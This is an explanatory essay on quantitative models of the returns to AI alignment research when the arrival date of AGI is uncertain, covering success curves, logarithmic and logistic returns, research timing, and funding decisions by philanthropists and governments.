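# Modelling the returns to alignment research when the arrival date of AGI is uncertain

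## What a model of returns to alignment research computes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats it as one part of safety research, alongside interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. Since about 2014, researchers have built a few quantitative models to estimate how much each extra unit of alignment research raises the chance of AGI going well, and how best to spread that research over time when nobody knows what year AGI will arrive.

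Private grant-makers are among those who need an answer. Manifund (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, said it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Its grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, involved a choice about timing as well as size. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs.

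Governments face the same choice. Canada and Germany have put 300 million Canadian dollars into LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. A team at Britain's AI Security Institute ran the Alignment Project, a fund that *Resolution (fka Sequent)* puts at £30 million. OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the same fund in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

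Computing power is the scarce resource inside AI companies. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and paying customers. The baseline scenario allocates 5 percent to safety. For comparison, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to align superintelligence, over four years. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use.

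These numbers are far apart, and it is hard to choose among them by intuition. There is no track record to extrapolate from because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Averages are also a poor guide to what one more researcher would add. If a thousand researchers together raise the chance of success by ten percentage points, the average contribution is a hundredth of a point. But a commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* argued that 500 people would probably achieve a lot more than half of what 1,000 would, in which case the next person to join would add less than the average.

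Uncertainty about dates can also bias people against working on early scenarios. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) imagined someone who gives AGI a 1 percent chance of arriving within two decades. If it doesn't arrive by then, the early scenario will usually look in hindsight as if it never had a chance, and few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste. He also saw a bias in the opposite direction, since people like their problems close and concrete, but he guessed that the fear of looking silly was stronger.

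### The three parts and the objective

The *research stock*, written R(t), is the accumulated alignment knowledge, people and tools available at date t. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single philanthropic funder, and its stock includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models that the funder's side could deploy. Spending adds to the stock with diminishing returns. Cook and Corlouer guess that doubling a year's research budget increases that year's addition by only 23 percent. The stock can also shrink, because knowledge goes out of date. It has no natural unit, but researcher-years will do for illustration if a year of irrelevant work counts for little.

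The *success curve*, Q(R), gives the probability that AGI goes well if it arrives when the stock of research is R. Its slope is the *marginal return*, the rise in the probability of success from one more unit of research. Modellers disagree about the curve's shape, particularly whether it rises by the same amount with each doubling of research or stays flat for a long stretch before turning steep.

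*AGI timelines* are a probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives, with density p(t). Cook and Corlouer ask the user for two points, such as a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 75 percent chance by 2060, and fit a log-normal distribution to them. Its density rises to a peak and then declines slowly into the distant future.

Put together, the three parts give the quantity that a funder would want to make as large as possible:

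U = ∫ p(t) × Q(R(t)) dt

U, the overall probability of success, is the chance that AGI arrives on each date multiplied by the chance that it goes well given the research done by then, summed over all dates. Timelines determine the weights in this sum, and the funder's decisions affect U only through R(t).

That last feature is a simplification, because funding policy work might delay AGI and so change p(t). Cook and Corlouer acknowledge this and expect the effect to be small, at least if AGI is near. They also discount later successes slightly because another catastrophe might come first. Gan's 2026 models depart further from the formula. They spread the danger over the months in which AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts, and safety knowledge lowers the danger in each of those months. Q therefore can't be evaluated at a single moment of arrival.

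Some inputs are easier to check against evidence than others. People and money can be counted, and a forecast of AGI's arrival can eventually be compared with the actual date. The success curve is harder to check because AGI arrives only once, with one research stock, and the outcome will provide almost no evidence about what would have happened with twice as much research. Every published success curve is therefore a judgment. So are most of the smaller parameters. Cook, who supplied the estimates for the 2022 model, reported thinking about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes only five.

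### A worked example

Suppose that AGI arrives either in 2030, with probability 0.4, or in 2040, with probability 0.6. The field will have accumulated 2,000 researcher-years by the earlier date and 10,000 by the later one. With 2,000 the chance of success is 20 percent; with 10,000 it is 50 percent. (All of these numbers are invented.) The integral becomes a sum of two terms:

U = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.08 + 0.30 = 0.38

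Of the 38 percentage points, 30 come from the 2040 branch, but most of those 30 would be there even if the funder did nothing. A funder deciding about the next grant needs to know how much that grant would change the total, so the branch's large share is not by itself a reason to give it most of the new money.

So add a small amount of work today, w. Some of it will lose its relevance before AGI arrives. Write n(t) for the fraction that still counts at date t. The stock at that date rises from R(t) to R(t) + n(t)w, and the chance of success rises by roughly Q′(R(t)) × n(t) × w, where Q′ is the slope of the success curve. Weight this by the chance of the date, add up over dates, and divide by w:

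marginal value of work today = Σ p(t) × Q′(R(t)) × n(t)

For each possible arrival date, the model multiplies together the chance that AGI arrives then, the slope of the returns curve at the stock of work the field will have reached, and the share of today's work that still counts. It then sums these products, or integrates them if the distribution over dates is continuous. Cotton-Barratt used essentially this product in 2015 to compare work aimed at early arrival with work aimed at late arrival.

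Calculating the effect in this example requires two more assumptions. The first is that each doubling of research adds the same amount to the chance of success, about 13 percentage points, which fits both figures above. The second is that work done in 2026 loses relevance at 3 percent a year, the rate in Cook and Corlouer's model. Under these assumptions, 100 extra researcher-years today have the following effect.

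| AGI arrives in | Chance of that date | Rise in success per 100 researcher-years | Share of today's work that still counts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.4 | 0.932 points | 0.89 | 0.33 points |
| 2040 | 0.6 | 0.186 points | 0.66 | 0.07 points |

The overall chance of success rises from 38.0 to 38.4 percent, and more than four fifths of the gain comes from the less likely date, 2030. This is almost entirely because the curve is steeper there. A hundred researcher-years are a twentieth of the 2030 stock and a hundredth of the 2040 stock, so under the doubling assumption they are five times as valuable at the earlier date. The 2040 row would contribute slightly more than the 2030 row if the two slopes were equal, and far more if the curve were still flat at 2,000 researcher-years and steep at 10,000.

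There is little evidence for the share of research that still counts when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer guessed in 2022 that between 1 and 30 percent of research on the language models of the day would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. For the research stock as a whole, they chose a milder loss of 3 percent a year, which leaves 43 percent after 28 years. With a loss of 12 percent a year, the 100 researcher-years in the example would add 0.25 points instead of 0.40, and over nine tenths of that would come from the case where AGI arrives in 2030. Cotton-Barratt calls a related loss *nearsightedness*, because people who work long before the event cannot yet see which problems will matter. The factor can also exceed one if today's work draws in researchers who would otherwise have done something else.

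*Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* compares research to drawing ideas from an urn. If AGI is far away, somebody else would probably have drawn today's good idea later anyway, which is a sound reason to value early work less in the 2040 branch. The flatter slope at 10,000 researcher-years already reflects the work of later researchers, so a modeller who also lowers n(t) because of them counts their effect twice.

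### How much, when, and for which date

The formula separates three decisions that people often conflate: how much to spend on alignment in total, when to spend it, and which arrival dates to prepare for.

U alone cannot determine total spending on alignment. The money has other uses, so the model also needs a value for a percentage point of success relative to those uses. Economists who study whole societies estimate this value in money. Jones (2025), as summarised in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), estimates that it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP every year to avert catastrophic risk from AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts actual spending on safety and alignment at close to zero percent of GDP. Both figures concern the size of the overall effort, and they don't settle whether a particular foundation should spend its entire endowment this decade.

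That foundation can hire a researcher now, or invest the money and hire researchers later. Waiting leaves more money to spend, and later research is less out of date when AGI arrives. But AGI may arrive before the money is spent, and money spent in a rush buys less research per dollar. Cook and Corlouer take the endowment as given and solve for the spending schedule that maximizes U. The best schedule depends on the size of the endowment. In their model, a funder with $40 billion should spend it at a much higher rate than one with $400 million.

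Preparing for a particular arrival date means choosing which kinds of work to fund. A project abstract from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research, recommends direct work on safety problems if human-level AI comes soon, and gives more weight to theory and capability building if it comes late. In the formula, each kind of work has its own n(t). A fix for current systems might count fully if AGI arrives in 2030 and hardly at all if it arrives in 2040, while the reverse might be true of a training programme for doctoral students.

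A funder who cares mostly about late arrival of AGI may still have to start some work now, because that work produces results slowly. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives outreach to students and building an AI safety community in China as examples. The same research note separates the probability of an arrival date from leverage, its term for the expected impact of an effort given that date. Leverage corresponds roughly to the slope multiplied by the share that still counts, and a funder needs both the probability and the leverage to choose.

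### What counts as success

This arithmetic means little until someone defines the outcome whose probability is Q. Cook and Corlouer leave that definition to the user and offer several candidates, including that AGI causes no existential catastrophe, that it is aligned with human values, and that it does not cause suffering on a vast scale. A world could meet one of these definitions without meeting another.

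Under a stricter definition of success in the worked example, the chance of success is 5 percent with 2,000 researcher-years and 30 percent with 10,000. The overall chance falls by nearly half, from 38 to 20 percent. The value of 100 extra researcher-years falls by only a sixth, from 0.40 to about 0.34 points, because it depends on the gap between the two chances, which narrows from 30 points to 25. Two people can therefore disagree widely about how likely things are to go well and still roughly agree about what the next grant is worth. The reverse can also happen. If success also requires that no small group uses obedient AI to seize power, the definition includes a danger that alignment research may do little to reduce, and the curve gets flatter.

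Cook and Corlouer advise users to leave out the worlds in which AGI goes well or badly whatever anyone does, and to draw the curve only for the worlds that research can affect. This doesn't change the best spending schedule, because scaling down every value of Q by the same factor, or adding a constant, leaves the peak of U in the same place. It does change the total value of the research, which matters to a funder comparing alignment with malaria nets. If half of the probability lies in worlds that nobody can influence, each extra researcher-year is worth half as much as the curve implies.

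The definition can also change which dates deserve attention. Forethought distinguishes preventing AI takeover from improving the future if AI does not take over. It judges that work on preventing takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research is fully automated in two to ten years, and that work on improving the future has the most if this takes more than ten years. One reason is that improving the future only helps if AI does not take over, which Forethought expects to be more likely if AI research is automated late. It presents this as a rough note based on its own estimates.

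## How the chance of success depends on research effort

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to draw a success curve for a poorly understood problem. He assumed that each problem has a fixed difficulty, D, and that it is completely solved once people have spent D on it and not solved at all before then. If funders knew D, the success curve would be a single step from 0 to 1. But for the problems he had in mind, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values, nobody knows D even to the nearest factor of ten. A funder can at best estimate the probability that D is no larger than the amount spent.

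If D is the amount of research effort that success requires, then Q(R) is the probability that D is at most R. Anyone who draws a success curve is therefore stating a belief about D. People who disagree about the curve's shape mostly disagree about how much anyone can know about D.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt offered a rough test for whether you are uncertain enough about the difficulty, D, to use his model. There should be no number X for which you would put more than a 30 percent chance on D lying between X and 10X. Such beliefs form a wide and fairly smooth hump on a logarithmic scale. He approximated the hump with a uniform distribution on that scale, running from x, the smallest plausible difficulty, to y, the largest. D is then equally likely to fall in any doubling within that range.

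The box has width w = ln(y/x), and its height must be 1/w for the probabilities to add up to one. By the time researchers have spent z, they have covered a width of ln(z/x). So:

chance of success by z = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Each doubling of z adds the same amount, ln 2 / w, to the chance of success. These are logarithmic returns. The slope of the curve gives the value of one more unit:

marginal return, before work starts = 1/(zw)

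This is a forecast from before anyone has tried. Suppose researchers have now spent z, would have recognised a solution, and haven't found one. Then D must be larger than z. The part of the box to the left of z disappears and the rest grows taller to compensate, which raises the figure:

marginal return, after z has failed = 1/(z(ln y − ln z))

Someone with no idea of the problem's scale would instead start from a power law, because it has the same form in any units. After z units of research have failed to solve the problem, this becomes a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit on the difficulty. The marginal return is then α/z, where α determines how fast the distribution's tail thins. Fallenstein and Mennen had suggested this distribution for the difficulty of building AGI. Cotton-Barratt suspected that most people would find it easier to guess the largest plausible difficulty than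 α.

The earlier worked example used invented figures of a 20 percent chance of success at 2,000 researcher-years and 50 percent at 10,000. Only one box fits them. It runs from about 680 to about 146,000 researcher-years, a width of 5.36 on the natural-log scale. The table gives the percentage points that another 100 researcher-years would add to the chance of success. Setting α to 0.233 makes the Pareto figure match the box figure at 2,000 researcher-years.

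| Researcher-years so far | Box, forecast before work starts | Box, after that much has failed | Pareto, after that much has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.93 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 0.26 | 0.023 |

The last two columns diverge because the box distribution has an upper limit. Someone who is certain that 146,000 researcher-years will be enough should be fairly hopeful after 100,000 without success. Someone with Pareto beliefs has no such limit to rely on, and would value the next 100 researcher-years less than a tenth as much.

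It isn't obvious which column suits alignment. The "after failure" figures assume that researchers would recognise a solution if they had one. But an alignment method might work on present systems and fail on AGI, or a sufficient method might already exist that nobody can confirm. If nobody can check before AGI arrives whether a method is sufficient, the lack of a recognised solution is only weak evidence about D, and the lower forecast in the first column is safer to use.

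The example also assumes more knowledge than Cotton-Barratt's test allows, because its box puts 43 percent of the probability on a single factor of ten. A box that passes the test must span a factor of at least 2,150, so doubling research adds at most 9 percentage points to the chance of success, compared with about 13 in the example.

Cotton-Barratt listed several situations in which the approximation breaks down. Some problems need a known minimum amount of work. If a task includes 1,000 units of routine work plus a part of unknown difficulty, the first 500 units can't solve it, and much of the probability may lie just above 1,000. Other problems have a slow method that is sure to work after, say, 100,000 units. Returns are then roughly logarithmic until the total gets close to 100,000, where they spike. It is hard to name such a fallback for alignment. Some problems have no solution, a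 possibility that the Pareto distribution excludes.

The possibility that alignment is insoluble is easy to add to the formula and greatly affects the result. In a follow-up on cost-effectiveness, Cotton-Barratt wrote the marginal return as k/z, with k = p/ln(y/z), where z is present spending and p is the probability of success by the time spending reaches y. Errors in y have little effect on k, which falls only to a third of its value if y is a million times present spending instead of a hundred times. But k is proportional to p, so someone who thinks alignment has a 10 percent chance of being soluble should value research at a tenth of what someone certain of its solubility would. He added a further correction for problems that are soluble but out of reach for now, such as sending people to other stars.

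For fusion research, the rule gives a return of about $22 per extra dollar, assuming annual spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1 trillion a year and an even chance of success by the time cumulative world spending reaches a hundred times today's total. Most of that value comes from getting fusion sooner. Alignment differs because a solution that arrives after AGI may be worth nothing.

### Whole fields

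The argument so far concerns a forecast about one problem. Cotton-Barratt made a stronger claim about whole fields, which he called the law of logarithmic returns. In a field with many different problems, actual results will tend to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested.

In a companion piece on the theory, Cotton-Barratt assumed that the difficulties of a field's problems are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold band of difficulty takes about ten times as much effort to clear as the one before it and yields about the same total benefit. Total benefit therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of effort. This also holds if researchers always choose the problem with the best ratio of benefit to effort.

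The logarithmic rule fits less well if researchers know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. He simulated a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, the marginal return fell by a factor of 1.4, while the rule predicts a factor of 2. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He was inclined to discount the discrepancy because it arises when the simulated field runs out of problems, while researchers in real fields usually find more.

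Some evidence suggests that returns to research are logarithmic. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern, though Cotton-Barratt accepts that using up the easy discoveries may not be the whole explanation. He also cites experience curves, in which unit costs fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles. Logarithmic returns imply such curves only if learning grows in proportion to output and the savings from separate improvements compound.

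Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the principle on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of people working in each field. The principle held except in the early phases of each discipline, where a square-root law fitted better. Progress also came in cycles. The result depended on what he counted, as new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics showed constant or even increasing returns.

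Under a square-root law, the marginal return at 10,000 researcher-years is 45 percent of what it was at 2,000, compared with 20 percent under a logarithmic law. A funder therefore has much less reason to concentrate on early arrival dates if the square-root law holds.

Measured by spending, alignment looks like a young field. Cook and Corlouer date the first spending on safety research to 2005 and guess that it then grew by 25 percent a year, reaching a cumulative total of roughly $198 million by 2022. At that growth rate, about half of all spending to date would have come in roughly the last three years. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2025 alone exceed that total, though they cover a broader category of work.

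I would not put much weight on the square root, though.

 

Cotton-Barratt himself doubted that a count of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress. A field's output can also grow without much change in the chance that AGI goes well. If safety depends on solving ten problems and the tenth is by far the hardest, researchers could solve the first nine on a perfect logarithmic schedule and leave the danger almost unchanged. The evidence from whole fields therefore only weakly supports a logarithmic Q, and most of the case for it rests on ignorance about D.

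### The S-shaped curve

Cook and Corlouer chose a different shape, the logistic curve:

Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−l(R − R0)))

R0 is the research stock at which the chance of success, Q, reaches 50 percent, and l sets the steepness of the curve. The slope is l × Q × (1 − Q), which is greatest at R0. Returns are increasing below R0, where each unit of research adds more than the one before it. A logarithmic curve never has increasing returns between its lower and upper limits. The full model replaces R with "preparedness", which combines research with influence over AI developers.

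Cook gave three guesses about how hard the problem is, each with a steepness and a chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. The other columns follow by arithmetic. Effort is measured in arbitrary units and adjusted for quality and relevance.

| Guess | Chance in 2022 | Steepness l | Points added by the next unit | Further units needed to reach 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 3.75 | 5.5 |
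| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 22 |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 0.19 | 64 |

The flat stretch is clearer in the paper's harsher case, which has a starting chance of success of 0.1 percent and a steepness of 0.1. The first ten additional units of research effort raise the chance from 0.1 to 0.27 percent, while the ten units just before the midpoint raise it from 27 to 50 percent. The second gain is about 135 times the first, so a small programme that stops early adds almost nothing to the chance of success.

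Early work on the flat part of the curve can still be valuable, because its value depends on the slope when AGI arrives. If other people's work brings total effort to the steep part by then, a unit of research done at the start is worth as much as one done at the end, apart from any loss of relevance. Early work is wasted if total effort never gets that far.

The flat stretch disappears if the chance of success is measured in log odds, ln(Q/(1 − Q)). For a logistic curve the log odds equal l(R − R0), a straight line, so every unit of research adds the same amount. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* discusses advice from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who thinks humanity is very likely doomed and recommends maximising the log odds of survival. But a funder who wants to maximise the overall probability U can't treat a rise from 0.1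 to 0.27 percent as equal to one from 27 to 50 percent, even though both increase the log odds by about 1.

Using a logistic curve implies that D is known fairly well. In the harsher case, the curve gives a 90 percent probability that between 40 and 98 more units are needed, a range of about two and a half to one. Cotton-Barratt's test for ignorance requires a range of thousands to one.

A middle position is that D follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The resulting success curve is also S-shaped, but the length of its flat stretch depends on how wide the bell is. If the bell is just wide enough to pass the 30 percent test, returns stop increasing when the chance of success is only about 1 in 700. On Cook and Corlouer's curve, they keep increasing until that chance is 1 in 2. So increasing returns are a serious concern only for people who think they can estimate the size of the problem.

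*Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) used survey data on German research groups in three fields and found that some of them were too small and would benefit from growing. This is direct evidence of increasing returns in research, but it concerns output per group rather than the probability of solving a particular problem. A funder might still take it as a reason to avoid spreading money over very small teams.

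### Arguments about the logarithmic rule

If returns are logarithmic, problems should differ less in tractability than people often suppose. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay from 2022, defines tractability as the share of a problem that a doubling of resources is expected to solve, and takes 10 percent as typical. One doubling would solve a problem ten times as tractable, but such problems are rare. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for a 10 percent chance of being solved. The essay argues that with this increase in resources, humanity would have a better chance than that of solving even the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

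The lower limit on the gain per doubling is stricter than it looks. If each doubling of research effort adds one percentage point to the chance of success, going from zero to certainty takes a hundred doublings, so the range of possible difficulties must span about thirty orders of magnitude. Hardly anyone is that uncertain about the difficulty of a problem they believe to be soluble. When people call a problem hopeless, they usually mean that it may be impossible or that nobody knows how to begin.

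The essay allows for both exceptions and uses teleportation as its example. People disagree about whether alignment is like teleportation in this respect. One commenter quoted Rob Bensinger's summary of MIRI's view, which was that MIRI saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem. If that is right, the 100-fold range is no reassurance about alignment.

Another commenter called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", to be dropped once you know something about the problem's structure. When COVID-19 appeared, increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have produced and distributed a vaccine, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion plausibly could. This is an example of Cotton-Barratt's known minimum cost. A third commenter had looked for ways to fund adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisations to give money to. Very neglected fields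 may lack the people and institutions needed to make the first doubling of funding useful, though early money can also create them.

A different challenge assumes that researchers generate many ideas and keep the best one. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of n ideas improves even more slowly than the logarithm of n. But if a few ideas are much better than the rest, the best one can improve much faster. When the share of ideas better than q falls as 1/q², the best idea improves with the square root of n, so four times as many ideas make the best one twice as good. This requires someone who can tell which idea is best, which may be the hardest part in alignment. Reasoning step by step can also beat collecting separate guesses, since each step builds on the last. But if each step multiplies the number of paths to explore, good judgment about which to ignore slows that growth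 without stopping it. Returns then stay logarithmic unless later steps are worth more than earlier ones.

*Give Up to Get More* (2026) considers how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems when the chance of success per attempt is known. It finds that problems of intermediate difficulty should get the most attempts and the hardest should get none. For instance, if an attempt is worth making only when it adds at least one percentage point to the chance of solving a problem, a problem with a 50 percent success rate gets about 6 attempts, one with a 2.7 percent rate gets about 37, and one with a 0.5 percent rate gets none. When more attempts are available, this threshold falls and some harder problems get attempts too. Alignment funders don't know these success rates, which makes their decision harder.

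In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the economist Wu (2026) models a researcher who can think up new approaches at a cost and divide effort among existing ones. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and only valid ones can succeed. The problem itself may be easy or hard, which determines how quickly valid approaches succeed. Failure could therefore mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard.

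The best strategy is to return to approaches that looked like failures. In one of Wu's examples, the researcher works on the first approach until time 1.06, then on a second until 2.12. By then the second approach has failed too, which suggests that the problem is hard and that the researcher may have abandoned the first approach too soon. The researcher splits effort between the two until 2.25, then starts a third. If the difficulty were known from the start, going back would never make sense.

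Wu also derives a version with a continuous range of approaches. If x is the breadth of the search, t the total effort, ν the rate at which breadth yields valid approaches and λ the speed at which they pay off, then for a known λ:

chance of success = 1 − exp(−νx(1 − exp(−λt/x)))

When λ is unknown, the chance of success is the average of this expression over the easy and hard cases. With x held fixed, even unlimited effort can't raise it above 1 − exp(−νx). This limit is 63 percent if the expected number of valid approaches among those under study is one, and 95 percent if it is three. A success curve plotted against total spending doesn't show this, because money for more work on existing approaches has a different effect from money for new ones.

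Wu's model also changes what a long run of failure implies. In Cotton-Barratt's box, z units of failed effort prove that D is greater than z. In Wu's model, enough failure suggests that all the approaches so far were flawed. Work on flawed approaches gives no evidence about how hard the problem is, so belief about its difficulty drifts back towards where it began. As long as even the hard version is soluble, the researcher never stops trying new approaches. Wu's curve has no flat stretch at the start because Wu assumes that a valid approach can succeed at any moment. If each approach needed years of groundwork first, increasing returns would reappear.

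### Research that makes the outcome worse

All these curves slope upwards. Alignment research could also make things worse, and then the marginal return would be negative.

Alignment research could lower the overall probability of success, U, by speeding up AI development. An AI system that does what its developers want is a more useful product, so some alignment techniques also improve capabilities. For example, teaching a system to infer human preferences may require it to understand human psychology much better. Such research changes the timelines p(t) by bringing AGI closer, so U can fall even while each unit of research raises Q.

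Alignment research could also make a dangerous release look acceptable. A developer that fears for its own survival or profits will hold back a system it considers too risky. But it would bear only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe, so it will tolerate more risk than would be good for everyone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer has a 40 percent chance of releasing AGI and that a release has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster. The overall risk of disaster is 20 percent. If research cuts the danger of a release to 30 percent, but this makes the developer 80 percent likely to release, the overall risk rises to 24 percent. Research increases the overall risk whenever it raises the chance of release by a larger factor than it lowers the danger of a release.

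Partial progress on alignment is most likely to do harm if alignment is very hard, developers don't realise it, and systems look safe until they suddenly fail. Fixing the visible faults of weaker systems would then make them profitable, and the profits would fund the next, more dangerous generation. If failures instead grow gradually and visibly with capability, partial progress reduces the damage, and developers get warnings they can act on.

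One reply, based on option value, is that a research programme is easier to stop than to start, so people who are unsure whether the work helps should keep it going while they find out. But institutions may not behave this way. Once people earn their living from a line of research, stopping it can be very hard, particularly when only they can judge whether it is any good.

Cook and Corlouer accept that heavy spending on AI risk might draw attention to AI and speed up investment in capabilities, but they note that more capable AI could also help with safety research. On balance they expect the effect on their results to be small. Their model can't test this judgment, since l is always positive and the logistic curve can only rise. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* reported that Luke Muehlhauser found almost all the AI governance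 interventions he looked into as likely to do harm as good. Technical research may have a better record.

The effect of a grant also depends on the kind of research it funds. Companies have commercial reasons to stop their chatbots from producing racist text, so a philanthropist who pays for that work may mostly replace money companies would have spent anyway, with little effect on safety or release dates. Companies have less reason to pay for theory that matters only for much more powerful systems and that any competitor could use. A grant for such theory is more likely to increase total research funding, which makes both its benefits and its possible harms larger.

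## The first timing models, 2014 to 2015

A success curve does not show when people should do the research, or whether they should spend the early years on something else, such as recruiting. The philosopher Ord (2014) addressed these questions in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which covers dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects and uses AI as its main example. The essay describes, without equations, five ways in which the value of an hour's work depends on when it is done. One favours waiting and four favour starting early.

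### Ord's case for building capacity first

Ord's reason to wait is *nearsightedness*, the difficulty of seeing in advance which work will matter. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that AI wasn't the most serious risk, that she had picked the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She would then have achieved more by working later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

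Ord's figure of one tenth can't be used as n(t), the share of work still relevant at arrival, because it also includes losses from work that somebody else would have done or that better tools would have made easy.

*Course setting* means finding out that a whole effort is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it. Ord's example is a community that trains specialists in one risk when it needs people who can work on several. Redirecting the effort is worth most at the start, because each year of delay wastes more work.

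*Self-improvement* is a lasting gain in ability that needs little maintenance. A degree is worth more at the beginning of a career than near the end because there is more time to use it. Ord also counts better time management and political influence as self-improvement. An organisation can improve itself by becoming more efficient or less likely to collapse.

*Growth* uses labour now to get more labour later. The money from an hour's work, invested in the stock market, might buy two hours of work after two or three decades. Recruiting can do better, because recruits bring in more recruits. Ord suggested that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Even at 20 percent growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 25 years. Ord expected a movement to level off once the most easily persuaded people had joined, and he warned that growing too quickly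 could change its values or make it fall apart.

*Serial depth* is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If alignment needs a long chain of discoveries, hiring thousands of researchers in the final year before AGI won't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this consideration. The business examples he knew suggested lead times of a couple of years at most, and he couldn't tell how that compared with the loss from working on the wrong problem.

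Nearsightedness about future risks does little to reduce the value of money, influence and supporters, because they can be redirected to whatever turns out to matter. A technical result about one AI design is much less flexible. Ord therefore recommended that people spend the following decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks to the decades after that. Career advice would shift over time from recruiting, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work.

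He guessed that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times what it otherwise would be. If that figure has the same baseline as his "less than a tenth", an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of technical research. He offered both figures only as plausible judgments.

Ord made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, earns academic respect for the subject, or gives donors something concrete to support. He valued each kind for its effect on later work. In July 2014, one of his readers extended this reasoning, commenting that people who only talk about doing research will attract others who like talking about it. If so, a movement that puts off its research for a decade won't be able to recruit the researchers it will need.

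### The forecasts he relied on

Ord's advice assumes that there is plenty of time. He took his dates from a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute where he worked. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the median among leading AI researchers was a 50 percent chance by 2050. Ord inferred that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away.

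Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe the survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They invited 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies, including 29 from a list of the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and told respondents to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science.

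Müller and Bostrom also asked when the chance of AGI would reach 10 percent. The median answer was 2022, eight years after Ord's essay and within the decade he wanted to devote mainly to building capacity. Whether that chance makes his plan wrong depends on how much more an hour of research would achieve if AGI came that soon.

### Why early arrival makes research more valuable

Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 that extra alignment research could achieve a great deal more if AGI comes early than if it comes late. He assumed that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, that each extra unit of research adds less than the one before, and that the number of people working on the problem will grow. If AGI comes early, little research will have been done, so an extra unit will raise the chance of success by more than it would after decades of work by a much larger field.

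Cotton-Barratt's argument concerns the total progress made by the time AGI arrives, whatever order people work in. People who start early may take the easiest problems and leave harder ones for everyone else. If AGI comes late, it is fair to object that the field gains nothing special from this, since later researchers would have solved the easy problems anyway. If AGI comes early, those researchers won't have had time to solve them, so the early work adds to the total.

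Ord accepted the point in a postscript to his essay, where he called it a "major additional reason" for early research and wrote that the effect could be large. He treated it as a hedge against AGI arriving early, in addition to his original five considerations.

Cotton-Barratt compared two scenarios. In S, people first face roughly human-level AGI within 20 years of 2015, or by 2035. In L, this happens 20 to 70 years after 2015. He left out later dates because present work probably matters less if AGI arrives after that. The boundary between S and L is somewhat arbitrary, but he put it where he thought the best strategies would diverge.

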